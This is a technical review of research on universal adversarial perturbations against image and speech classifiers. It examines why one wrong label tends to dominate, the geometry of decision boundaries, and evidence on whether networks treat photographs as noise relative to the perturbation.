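In each of the three settings, the class that won most often was the highest-ranked one still allowed. This held even for "up", which came next after "left" and "unknown" but led "stop" by less than half a percentage point. The ranking is less reliable further down, where "right" and "go" won runs but the slightly higher-ranked "stop" and "no" didn't. "Silence", which fills nearly the whole input space, comes second from last at 17.9%.

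The linear illustration shows why the method works. In the linear case, the logits for the perturbation alone are $f(v) = s + b$, so apart from the constant $b$, raising the confidence in class $t$ means giving $t$ the largest shift. Every image then moves towards $t$, even though the optimisation used no images. A deep network needn't behave this way, so it is a real finding that this one does.

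Explaining a class's dominance by the network's "sensitivity" to its patterns is circular if the only evidence for that sensitivity is that the patterns fool many inputs. An independent measure, such as the smallest norm at which a pattern alone reaches a given confidence, would avoid this problem. Vadillo and colleagues compared the classes by fooling ratio. Their result is still informative, because perturbations computed without recordings showed which classes dominate when the algorithm uses recordings. It remains unknown why the network responds more strongly to "left" than to "right".

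They also describe the patterns as belonging to the data distribution. The experiment doesn't establish that, because an optimiser that only raises confidence could exploit a peculiarity of the model's weights. They leave identifying the underlying data features to future work.

### Shared directions across boundaries

A geometric explanation starts from the boundaries between classes. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, $r(x)$, meets the nearest boundary at a right angle, so it records which way the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed $r(x)$ for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each vector to length 1, and placed them side by side in a matrix:

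$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

They then applied a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the boundary orientations. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the values would decline slowly, as they do for random vectors.

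Even random directions from this small set are effective. A random vector of norm 2,000 within the span of the leading 100 directions fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random vectors. The optimised universal perturbation fooled even more, because the algorithm picks the best direction in the set.

A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, so all the vectors in $N$ lie along one line. With $K$ classes, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is perpendicular to $w_j - w_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$. These differences span at most $K-1$ dimensions, however many pixels there are, so we should expect shared directions in any classifier that is even roughly linear. Shared directions explain why one perturbation can fool many images, but the 2017 test doesn't record which labels the images move to, so it doesn't explain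 why one label dominates.

Vadillo and colleagues added a comparison with random noise. Their network converts each waveform into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the frequencies in each short slice of sound, before classifying it. In the raw waveforms, the singular values of the adversarial perturbations declined about as slowly as those of random noise, so there was no small set of shared directions. After conversion, the perturbations' singular values declined quickly, but those of random noise declined even faster. The conversion itself evidently concentrates any change to the waveform in a few directions, so a fast decline there is not evidence about the network's boundaries.

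For that reason they also tested how well the directions fooled the network and which wrong labels it predicted. They took the first 50 singular vectors from each set and scaled them to a norm of 100, about the size of the change their universal perturbations produce in the converted form.

| Source of the 50 singular vectors | Mean fooling ratio | Vectors that send over half their errors to "left" or "unknown" |
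|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbations | 56.3% | 84% |
| Random perturbations | 18.7% | 32% |

For 62% of the adversarial vectors, "left" and "unknown" together received more than 80% of the errors. Their combined share exceeded 70% for only 2% of the vectors from random noise. The shared directions in this network therefore lead mostly to the classes that dominate under universal perturbations. Random mixtures of up to 100 leading directions had a fooling ratio of about 48%, but this fell to about 18% when the mixture included 500, because the lower-ranked directions contribute almost nothing.

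The 56.3% is higher than the 37.9% for the universal perturbations themselves, but the comparison isn't fair because Vadillo and colleagues added the singular vectors directly to the converted sound. An attacker has to change the waveform, and a fixed change to the waveform changes the converted form differently for each recording.

The test is also partly circular, because the singular vectors summarise DeepFool perturbations and the universal algorithm adds up DeepFool steps. If "left" and "unknown" are the nearest wrong classes for most recordings, both calculations will favour them. The test therefore leaves open why these two classes border on so many others. Even with the vectors from random noise, many of the misclassified recordings are labelled "left" or "unknown". This is perhaps not surprising for "unknown", which is a natural label for a damaged command.

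Adding up such steps can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. In a linear classifier, a step that moves an image from class $i$ to class $a$ runs along $w_a - w_i$. Steps into $a$ from different classes all contain $w_a$, so that part accumulates, while the $w_i$ parts differ and partly cancel. The growing perturbation then changes which boundary is nearest. Suppose an image has logits (3, 6, 4.5) for classes A, B and C, and equal gaps in logits mean equal distances to the boundary. The image is classified as B, and its nearest boundary is with C. If earlier steps have shifted the logits by $(+1.5, -0.5, -1)$, they become (4.5, 5.5, 3.5). The nearest boundary is now with A, so the next step also goes towards A.

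This feedback would explain why different runs of the same algorithm on the speech network produced different dominant labels. The order of the recordings determines the early steps, and later steps reinforce whatever those favoured. It would also explain why another class takes over when one is barred. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in these networks, and it applies most clearly to the original step-by-step algorithm. Gradient descent on an average loss doesn't move to one nearest boundary after another, although it can also strengthen a direction once that direction starts to improve the loss.

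Boundaries can also be curved. According to Vadillo and colleagues' summary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later found directions along which the boundaries near many images curve towards the image, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cross them. Vadillo and colleagues didn't measure curvature in their speech network, but they name it as the obvious next thing to examine.

### The perturbation outweighs the image

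Zhang and colleagues compare the network's output for perturbed images with its output for the perturbation alone, because they argue that comparing perturbed images with the originals makes dominance hard to understand. In their VGG-16 experiment, the classes with the highest logits for the perturbation alone were almost exactly those with the highest average logits over all perturbed images. Most of these classes were also among the labels the network gave most often. On this account, "brain coral" dominates because the perturbation contributes more to the network's output than the photographs do, and the perturbation's own top class is "brain coral".

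They traced the effect through the network with 100 randomly chosen images. At each layer they averaged the activity of every channel, then measured the cosine similarity between the response to the perturbed image and the responses to the clean image and the perturbation alone. In the first few layers, the response to the perturbed image was closer to that of the clean image. In most later layers, especially the deepest ones, it was closer to that of the perturbation, even though the perturbation is faint in the pixels.

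As the fooling ratio rose during the optimisation, the logits of the perturbed images became more like those of the perturbation and less like those of the clean images. The loss explains only the move away from the clean images, because it penalises similarity between $f(x)$ and $f(x+v)$ but doesn't include $f(v)$.

A loss that directly maximised the similarity between $f(v)$ and $f(x+v)$ mostly did worse than the original loss. The fooling ratio fell from 96.4% to 91.1% on VGG-19 and from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152, but was practically unchanged on GoogLeNet. Combining the two losses also did worse than using the original alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the optimisation arrives at a dominant label by itself, whatever the exact loss.

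The linear example makes the match between the two sets of logits less surprising. In that example, the average logit vector of the perturbed images is $f(v) + W\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average image. If the average image favours no class strongly, the two rankings will agree for any perturbation with a large enough shift. So the match describes what dominance looks like inside the network and shows that the network is roughly additive in this respect. It doesn't explain why the optimisation settled on a pattern that resembles "brain coral" to the network.

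The perturbation doesn't outweigh every image, either. Zhang and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs, and each left between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 images with their original label. Every pair of these resistant sets shared more than 1,000 images, whereas random sets of the same size would have shared fewer than 45. Resistant images also overlapped across networks. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 each kept the labels of nearly 5,000 images, and 2,749 of these were the same, about six times what chance would give. A preliminary inspection suggested that the resistant images contain more edges, strong contrast and repeated patterns. In the linear example, images resist when their own class leads the dominant one by a wide margin. Strong repeated patterns may produce such a lead, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the margins.

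### Neural collapse

Ye, Cheng and Huang look for the cause in the last set of features before the class scores. They rely on neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 in networks that go on training after they already fit their training labels. The features of images in the same class gather around a single point, the class mean, until the differences between them almost vanish. If $h_{i,c}$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th image in class $c$ and $\mu_c$ is the mean for that class, then

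$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\big\{(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top\big\} \to 0$$

Ye, Cheng and Huang reason that if the network has discarded most of the differences between images, a perturbation that fools one image will tend to fool others, so their method attacks this layer. They conclude that the perturbation gathers the features of most images around a new direction in feature space, and the images therefore receive the perturbation's own label. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes their method similarly, giving convergence to class means as the reason one perturbation can fool so many images.

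To check this, they compared the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes, before and after adding the perturbation. The relative spread within classes was smaller afterwards, which they interpreted as a stronger collapse. But they grouped the perturbed images by predicted label, which the network derives from the same features, so the grouping itself accounts for some of the smaller spread. If they grouped the clean images by their correct labels, as is usual in work on neural collapse, the two measurements aren't quite comparable.

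They also cite as evidence that one training image per class was almost as good as fifty. Collapse predicts this, because images that share nearly the same features are redundant. But Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation computed only from images of a single class was nearly as effective on all 1,000 classes as one computed from images of all of them. Collapse doesn't predict this result, because similarity within a class can't explain why the perturbation worked on classes that the optimisation never used.

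Neural collapse is also a poor explanation for which label dominates. In its ideal form, the class means lie at equal distances and angles from one another, so no class has a special position. The dominance of "brain coral" would have to come from departures from this ideal, or from the way earlier layers turn small pixel changes into feature changes. Neural collapse also describes the features of clean images, and the same pixel change can in principle affect two photographs differently even if their features are nearly identical. Collapse may make universal perturbations easier to find, but the evidence that they lead to a single wrong label comes from measurements on perturbed images, not from the theory.

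### Predicting the label in advance

Most of these accounts address why some label dominates. In the linear example, a large common shift normally makes one label dominate. The shared boundary directions show how such a shift can exist, and the layer measurements on VGG-16 show the perturbation prevailing in a real network. None of these accounts can be used to predict the label before someone has computed the perturbation or at least the boundary directions. On all nine networks that Ye, Cheng and Huang tested, the class that the network assigns to the finished perturbation matches the most frequent label, but an attacker who has the perturbation could also find that label by looking at the network's predictions.

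Region size can be used to predict the dominant label beforehand, but the prediction is wrong for the speech network. Ranking classes by confidence-only perturbations correctly identified the leading classes without using any recordings. This is the best predictor so far, though Vadillo and colleagues tried it on only one small network with 12 classes.

Ye, Cheng and Huang provide a partial counterpart on ImageNet. They computed targeted perturbations for VGG-16 towards ten randomly chosen classes and towards "brain coral", which dominated their untargeted perturbation on that network. The targeted success rate was 93.7% for "brain coral" and between 72.7% and 83.7% for the other ten. With an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, the rate was 91.4% for "brain coral" and between 24.3% and 82.3% for the others. The dominant class was the easiest target with both methods, as the sensitivity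 hypothesis implies. But the comparison leaves out 989 classes, some of which might be just as easy, and they already knew which class was dominant when they chose it as a target. A proper test would rank all 1,000 classes by targeted success before computing any untargeted perturbation.

Ye, Cheng and Huang also found "brain coral" to be the dominant label on GoogLeNet and VGG-19, while the other six networks each had a different one. They used a loss on the features, whereas Zhang and colleagues got the same label on VGG-16 with a loss on the logits, so the label isn't specific to one optimisation method. Its dominance on three networks suggests that the training images or similarities in design have some influence, but the different labels on the other six show that ImageNet alone doesn't determine it.

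The dominant label also depends on which images are used in the optimisation. When Zhang and colleagues used images from a single class, repeated runs mostly produced the same dominant label, but switching to another class produced a different one. Since the network was the same, it must have several labels that can dominate. In the linear example, the best target for images of class $i$ is the label that can most easily overcome the lead of $i$, which varies with $i$. An optimisation over all classes has to find one direction that works for most of them. A single ranking of the network's labels may predict the dominant label in that case, but it can't do so when the attacker uses images from only one class.

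## Does the network classify the perturbation and treat the image as noise?

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed that a universal perturbation is a feature and that the photograph behaves like noise to it, which reverses the usual description of an adversarial example as a photograph with a little noise on top. In a short workshop version, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wrote a little more cautiously that universal perturbations "behave like features". Both versions of the claim need evidence that the network responds to the perturbation as it would to an object of some class, and that the photograph makes little difference to that response.

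### Comparing three logit vectors

The method treats an adversarial example as the sum of two inputs. Zhang and colleagues feed the network the photograph $a$, the perturbation $b$ and the sum $c = a + b$, one at a time. They keep all the scores from each run, which gives three logit vectors, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. They then compute the Pearson correlation between each part and the sum:

$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma(L_a)\,\sigma(L_c)}$$

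and likewise for $L_b$. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together across the classes in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Zhang and colleagues take the input with the higher correlation to be the one that contributed more to the network's output.

Suppose a network with four classes produces the scores (4, 0, 0, 0) for a photograph, (1, 3, 0, 0) for a perturbation and (4, 6, 0, 0) for their sum. The averages are 1, 1 and 2.5. Subtracting them leaves (3, −1, −1, −1), (0, 2, −1, −1) and (1.5, 3.5, −2.5, −2.5), so

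$$r(L_a,L_c) = \frac{6}{\sqrt{12}\,\sqrt{27}} \approx 0.33, \qquad r(L_b,L_c) = \frac{12}{\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{27}} \approx 0.94$$

The perturbation has the higher correlation, and the sum gets the perturbation's label. The sum's scores equal half the photograph's scores plus twice the perturbation's. Adding the two sets would have given (5, 3, 0, 0) and kept the photograph's label. A deep network can weaken one input and amplify the other because its layers are not linear.

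To check that the correlation indicates which input's label a sum will get, Zhang and colleagues added pairs of ordinary photographs together. In one case the scores for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of a photograph labelled "wood rabbit" and 0.19 with the other's, and the network also labelled the sum "wood rabbit". They repeated this on VGG-19 with 1,000 random pairs. The sum kept the label of one of the two photographs in 445 pairs, and in 96% of these, that photograph had the higher correlation. Across the 445 pairs, the higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower one 0.27.

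In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a label that belonged to neither photograph. The two correlations were closer together in these pairs, averaging 0.63 and 0.33, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as neither photograph being clearly dominant. So the check works well only on the pairs it applies to, which are fewer than half. It also uses two photographs of similar strength, whereas a universal perturbation changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels.

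To see what the measure gives for actual noise, they also added Gaussian noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The typical change to a pixel was about 25 brightness levels, more than twice the largest change a universal perturbation may make. The scores for the noisy photograph still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean one, and only a low correlation with those for the noise alone.

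### Universal and image-dependent perturbations

A targeted universal perturbation towards "sea lion" on VGG-19 gave the opposite result. The scores for the perturbed photograph followed the perturbation's scores, and their correlation with the clean photograph's scores was close to zero. The scatter plot of $L_c$ against $L_a$ looked much like the earlier plot of $L_c$ against the scores for Gaussian noise. The phrase "images behave like noise" comes from this resemblance.

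The main paper uses a single photograph for all these comparisons. *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) adds three more photographs, each on a different network. In each cell below, the left number is the sum's correlation with the photograph, and the right number is its correlation with whatever was added to the photograph.

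| Added to the photograph | Lorikeet, VGG-19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Targeted universal perturbation | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted image-dependent perturbation | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
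| Untargeted image-dependent perturbation | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

The targeted universal perturbations dominated in all three cases. The networks predicted the target class with near certainty: "sea lion" for the images of the lorikeet and the space shuttle, and "fig" for the water tower.

Untargeted universal perturbations also outweigh the photograph, but less strongly than targeted ones, and the two kinds differ much more in confidence than in correlation. VGG-19 labelled the lorikeet "Yorkshire terrier" with only 6% confidence. ResNet-152 labelled the space shuttle "chow", a breed of dog, with 16%, and AlexNet labelled the water tower "bib" with 7%. With confidence this low, it is hard to say that the network recognised a dog or a bib.

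The loss probably explains part of the weakness. The untargeted loss in the 2020 paper stops improving for an image once some wrong class outscores the correct one by a fixed margin, so it doesn't favor perturbations that make one wrong class score well above the others. The "brain coral" perturbation for VGG-16 came from a different loss, which Zhang and colleagues introduced a year later. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) nevertheless presents the 2020 result as a finding about universal perturbations in general, without separating targeted from untargeted ones.

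Image-dependent perturbations behave differently on this measure. With untargeted ones, the scores for the sum follow the photograph almost as closely as they do with random noise, yet the label changes. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a perturbation has no features of its own and forms them only when combined with its photograph. They point out that these perturbations break the method's assumption of two independent inputs, since an attacker computes $b$ from $a$.

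The new labels suggest a simpler reason for the high correlations. The lorikeet became a macaw, the space shuttle an airliner and the water tower a beacon. Each new class resembles the old one, so it probably already had a high score. The perturbation would then only need to reorder a few of the top scores, leaving the other 990 or so nearly unchanged. When the target was "sea lion" instead, the lorikeet's correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.62. On AlexNet, where the target was "fig", the correlations for the photograph and the perturbation were almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.37.

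VGG-19 also responds to image-dependent perturbations on their own. Judging by the axes of the published plots, its scores for them reach about 50, while its scores for random noise stay within about 5 of zero. The plots don't show which label the network assigns to an isolated perturbation. If it labeled the targeted one "sea lion", the claim that image-dependent perturbations behave like noise would be true of the full list of scores but not of the label.

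Some photographs also resist universal perturbations. VGG-19 labelled one photograph "pineapple" with near certainty and kept that label under both a targeted and an untargeted universal perturbation. With the targeted perturbation, the correlation was 0.85 for the photograph and 0.28 for the perturbation. With the untargeted one, the correlations were 0.96 and −0.11. The pineapple photograph also had the stronger correlation when Zhang and colleagues added a photograph of a jeep to it, at 0.91 compared with −0.08 for the jeep.

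They conclude that the strength of the photograph's own features decides whether a universal perturbation can fool the network. The jeep example keeps this from merely restating the result, because one could test the strength of a photograph's features without any perturbation. But the jeep is only one photograph. A convincing test would rank many photographs by how often they prevail over other photographs, then check whether the ranking predicts which ones resist the perturbation.

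### What the correlation leaves out

If the scores for the photograph and the perturbation are uncorrelated, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the square of each one's correlation with $L_c$ gives the share of the variation in $L_c$ that it accounts for. A correlation of 0.95 would then mean that the perturbation accounts for about 90% of the variation, not that it caused 95% of the output. In the four-class example, the shares are 0.11 and 0.89, which add up to 1 because $L_c$ is an exact mixture of the other two sets of scores.

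In real networks, the separate effects of the photograph and the perturbation do not account for all the variation. With the targeted universal perturbation on the lorikeet, the perturbation accounts for about 90% and the photograph for less than 1%, which leaves roughly 9%. The remainder is about 27% with the untargeted perturbation. On AlexNet it is about 55%, more than the perturbation's own share of 38%. The remainder comes from the way the photograph and the perturbation interact inside the network, and treating one as signal and the other as noise leaves out this interaction.

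The correlation also does not measure scale. In the plots for the lorikeet, the highest score for the perturbed photograph is well over 100, while the highest score for the targeted perturbation alone is below 100. The network's response to the perturbation seems to be stronger with a photograph underneath, whereas real noise would normally blur a signal. This is another sign that the photograph contributes to the response.

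A single extreme score can produce a high correlation on its own. If two lists of 1,000 scores have unrelated random values with a standard deviation of 1 for 999 classes, and both have a score of 50 for the remaining class, their correlation is about 0.71, although they agree only on that class. A targeted perturbation creates this kind of extreme score. Zhang and colleagues argue that all the scores carry information, and their test with pairs of photographs supports this for photographs. Testing it for targeted perturbations would require recomputing the correlation without the target class.

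A perturbation takes values between −10 and 10, so on its own it is a nearly uniform image with faint texture, unlike anything in the training set. The network must assign a class to any input, even a completely blank one, so the class it assigns to the perturbation is evidence only because it matches the class it assigns to perturbed photographs.

The noise test on AlexNet shows why a blank input would be a useful control. The scores for the noisy water tower had a correlation of 0.92 with those for the clean photograph and 0.56 with those for the noise. If the scores for the photograph and the noise were uncorrelated, the squares of these two correlations could add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.16. The two sets of scores must therefore have a correlation of at least about 0.19 with each other. AlexNet probably gives some classes higher scores than others whatever the input, and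 that shared tendency raises every correlation. The 0.62 for its untargeted universal perturbation is much less impressive given that noise reaches 0.56. Subtracting the scores for a blank input from all three vectors would remove the shared tendency.

This weakens the result for untargeted perturbations, particularly on AlexNet. It does not overturn the result for targeted perturbations, where the gap between the two correlations is far too large for a shared tendency to explain.

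### Training on unrelated photographs

If photographs are only background noise to a universal perturbation, it should not matter much which photographs are used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues also tested this prediction. They computed targeted perturbations for networks trained on ImageNet, using either ImageNet's own training images or photographs from COCO, VOC or Places365, a collection of scenes, and tested them all on ImageNet. The table gives the targeted success rate, averaged over eight target classes.

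| Network | ImageNet | COCO | VOC | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.6% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.9% | 59.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| VGG-19 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 66.3% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 62.5% |

The other collections do almost as well as ImageNet. The largest loss is seven percentage points, for Places365 on VGG-19, and nearly all of it comes from one target class, "fig", where the success rate was 74.4% with ImageNet images but 24.3% with Places365. Without "fig", the averages are 71.2% for ImageNet and 70.3% for Places365. The Places365 perturbation for "fig" was still a strong universal perturbation, changing the label of 94.3% of images, but it changed most of them to labels other than "fig". One failed optimisation could explain this, but COCO also gave a low rate for "fig" on this network,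 at 51.6%.

Zhang and colleagues found the same on four networks trained on CIFAR-100. The averages for the other collections were within three percentage points of those for CIFAR-100's own images, and on three of the four networks COCO did slightly better.

This is good evidence that the perturbation doesn't depend on matching the photographs' labels, or on the photographs containing objects from the network's own classes. It is weaker evidence that photographs are noise, because COCO, VOC and Places365 all consist of ordinary photographs with the same kinds of edges, textures and lighting as ImageNet, and many of the same objects. An optimisation that averages over thousands of photographs should give similar results for any large and varied collection, even if each photograph has a considerable effect.

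The results for small samples support this more modest reading. On VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training images:

| Training images | Success rate, ImageNet images | Success rate, Places365 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 82.6% | 83.5% |

The source of the images makes no difference when there are 1,000 or more, but with only ten, whether the attack works at all depends on the source. Individual photographs therefore seem to matter a great deal, with their differences averaging out in a large sample. If photographs were interchangeable noise, ten scenes should work about as well as ten ImageNet photographs.

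The original 2017 algorithm depends much more on its training images. Zhang and colleagues quote earlier results in which its fooling ratio on GoogLeNet was 28.2% with photographs from another dataset, compared with the 78.9% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained with ImageNet images. On AlexNet, the ratios were 73.1% and 93.3%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a good universal perturbation doesn't have to exploit the shape of the boundaries near particular images, as the original algorithm does. That seems reasonable, but the same figures show that insensitivity to the choice of photographs is a property of their method, not of universal perturbations in general.

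The test didn't include their own untargeted perturbations either. Computing the loss for those requires the correct label of every training image, and COCO and Places365 photographs don't have ImageNet labels.

### White images and random noise

The choice of background images matters when computing a targeted perturbation. Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations towards "sea lion" on VGG-19 using plain white images, and again using Gaussian noise. The perturbation from white images changed the label of 37.0% of ImageNet photographs but sent only 0.1% to "sea lion", the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The perturbation from Gaussian noise changed 33.5% and sent practically none to the target. With COCO photographs as the background, the success rate for the same class and network was 72.3%.

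The two perturbations failed in different ways. The one made from white images looked similar to successful ones, and VGG-19 classified it as "sea lion" when given it alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that the backgrounds were empty, so the optimisation never had to make the pattern withstand interference from a photograph. VGG-19 classified the one made from Gaussian noise as "zebra", which they attribute to its stripes. They say that the optimisation could not learn meaningful features of the target from noise, but this mostly describes the failure without explaining it.

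In the white-image result, VGG-19 classified the pattern as a sea lion when it received the pattern alone, but almost never when the pattern was added to a photograph. So a pattern can have the features of a class, in the sense that the network recognises it in isolation, without dominating the photographs it is added to. In the speech network of Vadillo and colleagues, by contrast, raising the network's confidence in the isolated perturbation was enough to produce a universal perturbation. Whether recognition in isolation carries over to perturbed inputs evidently depends on the network or the type of data.

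The successful perturbations also keep their effect when added to photographs, because the researchers optimised them on thousands of photographs to do so. Saying that photographs behave like noise to such a pattern therefore partly describes how the researchers made it. It is still a discovery that such patterns exist within a budget of 10 brightness levels, and that the network recognises them in isolation, which the optimisation objective did not require.

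It is less clear why noise is such a poor substitute for photographs. A plausible reason is that photographs activate units throughout the network, while random noise activates a different and more limited set, so a pattern's effect on one is a poor guide to its effect on the other. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues obtained competitive untargeted perturbations from artificial jigsaw-like images, and suggest that artificial images should imitate the properties of natural ones. The background evidently doesn't have to be a photograph, as long as it affects the network roughly as one would.

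Photographs also influence which label becomes dominant, as the runs with images of a single class showed. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack Supplementary Material* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists the labels from those runs. Images of carbonara led to "brain coral", quilts to "candle", accordions to "peacock" and tow trucks to "dome". Two dog breeds led to similar animals: miniature pinschers to "Irish wolfhound" and Sussex spaniels to "timber wolf". Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because shields led to "German short-haired pointer". The photographs aren't noise in the usual sense, because they can have a large effect on which perturbation the optimisation finds, even if they have little effect on the output once the perturbation is finished.

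### Evidence from inside the network

Correlations between logits describe only the last step of the network's computation. Zhang and colleagues measured some of the earlier steps in 2021, layer by layer, on VGG-16. In one of two controls in their supplement, uniform random noise changed the network's response to a photograph only in the shallow layers, so not every small change dominates the deep layers as a universal perturbation does.

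The other control was a perturbation from GD-UAP, an older method designed only to make units at every layer more active. Its objective contains no labels and doesn't compare the outputs for clean and perturbed images. In most of the later layers, the network's response to the perturbed photograph was again closer to its response to the perturbation alone than to its response to the clean photograph, although the effect was weaker in the last few. This supports the claim for untargeted perturbations better than the 2020 correlations do, because the pattern appeared under a very different objective.

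*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* comes from another research group and uses another measure. Its authors convert the activations of the units in a layer $l$ into probabilities $p_l(k)$ with a softmax and compute the entropy:

$$H_l = -\sum_k p_l(k)\,\log p_l(k)$$

The entropy is high when many units are about equally active and low when a few stand out. With four units, equal activity gives $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.17. They measured the entropy for clean photographs, the same photographs with a targeted universal perturbation, and the perturbation alone.

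In ResNet-50, clean and perturbed photographs had similar entropies in the shallow layers. In the middle layers, some perturbed photographs had lower entropy, but the two groups still overlapped. In the deep layers, the groups separated clearly, and the entropies of the perturbed photographs were close to the very low entropy of the perturbation alone. The six other networks tested gave similar results.

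This fits the claim that the perturbation dominates in the deep layers, but entropy measures only how concentrated the activity is, not which units are active. A perturbed photograph and an isolated perturbation could therefore have the same entropy while activating entirely different units. The perturbations were also all targeted and made with the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues, so the study confirms the result for the kind of perturbation where it was already strongest.

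The defence in the same paper creates low-entropy versions of clean images and fine-tunes the network to classify them correctly. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on perturbed images from 13.4% to 61.7%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by only two percentage points from 73%. The perturbed image therefore still contains the content of the photograph. A short round of training is enough for the network to use that content, so if photographs behave like noise to a universal perturbation, it is because of the network's particular weights.

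### Dominant patterns

In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues turn the claim into an objective. With their cosine loss, they search for a pattern $v$ that comes as close as possible to satisfying

$$f(x + v) = f(v) \quad \text{for all photographs } x, \qquad \|v\|_\infty \le 10$$

Networks classified the resulting patterns with high confidence when the patterns were the only input. VGG-19 classified its pattern as a common iguana with 100.00% confidence (rounded), and the confidences of VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 were between 93.9% and 99.95%. To a person, the patterns look like regular textures.

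They compared layer outputs in VGG-19 using structural similarity, a measure normally used to judge image quality. On 10,000 test photographs, the outputs for the perturbed photograph gradually became less similar to those for the clean photograph and more similar to those for the pattern as depth increased. By the end of the convolutional layers, they were already closer to those for the pattern. The loss applies only to the logits, so it doesn't determine the depth at which this happens.

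However, dominant patterns are weak independent support for Zhang and colleagues' claim, because the equation above makes that claim the goal of the optimisation. Finding a pattern that makes photographs irrelevant shows that such patterns exist, but not that ordinary universal perturbations work this way. Ye, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that dominant patterns can serve as universal perturbations, but that most universal perturbations are not dominant patterns.

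They also describe dominant patterns as independent of the data and a property of the network alone, which their own results partly contradict. The table gives the pattern's class for three sets of training images. The last set consists of artificial images of only four classes.

| Network | ImageNet | COCO | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | sock | church | brain coral |
| VGG-19 | common iguana | common iguana | spider monkey |
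| ResNet-152 | theater curtain | theater curtain | vestment |
| DenseNet-121 | carton | theater curtain | borzoi |

Two of the four networks kept the same class across ImageNet and COCO, and none did with the artificial images. Ye, Qin and colleagues report that repeated runs with ImageNet and COCO gave a stable class in each setting, so the changes between the two datasets are probably not due to chance in the optimisation. The choice of photographs affects which pattern the optimisation produces, even when the objective is to make the photographs irrelevant.

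The later method of Ye, Cheng and Huang provides the strongest evidence that networks classify untargeted perturbations, and this evidence doesn't rely on correlations. The method's loss doesn't include the network's output for the perturbation alone. Yet on all nine networks, the class the network gave the perturbation alone was also its most frequent label for perturbed images. On each network, such a match would happen by chance about once in 1,000 attempts.

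The evidence that the network classifies the perturbation is less consistent across networks. VGG-19 gave nearly all perturbed photographs the perturbation's own label. AlexNet changed nearly every photograph's label, but only about a third received the perturbation's label. Most received another class that depended on both the photograph and the perturbation.

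## Does the network need the same directions to classify correctly?

Jetley and colleagues argued in 2018 that the directions in image space along which a small change fools a network are the same ones it uses to classify ordinary images. If so, suppressing the network's response to those directions must reduce its accuracy. The alternative is that a network can label a universal perturbation "sea lion" without using anything like that pattern to recognise real sea lions. The paper's experiments used convolutional networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

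### How to find the directions

A direction in image space is a pattern, $\hat{d}$, and an image's component along it, $x \cdot \hat{d}$, measures how strongly the image contains that pattern. Jetley and colleagues looked for directions along which the boundary of a class curves the same way near many images.

A second-order approximation shows why curvature matters. Suppose the network labels an image $k$, and class $c$ trails by $g$ points. Moving the image a distance $s$ along $\hat{d}$ changes the difference between the two scores to

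$$F_c(x+s\hat{d}) - F_k(x+s\hat{d}) \approx -g + bs + \tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$$

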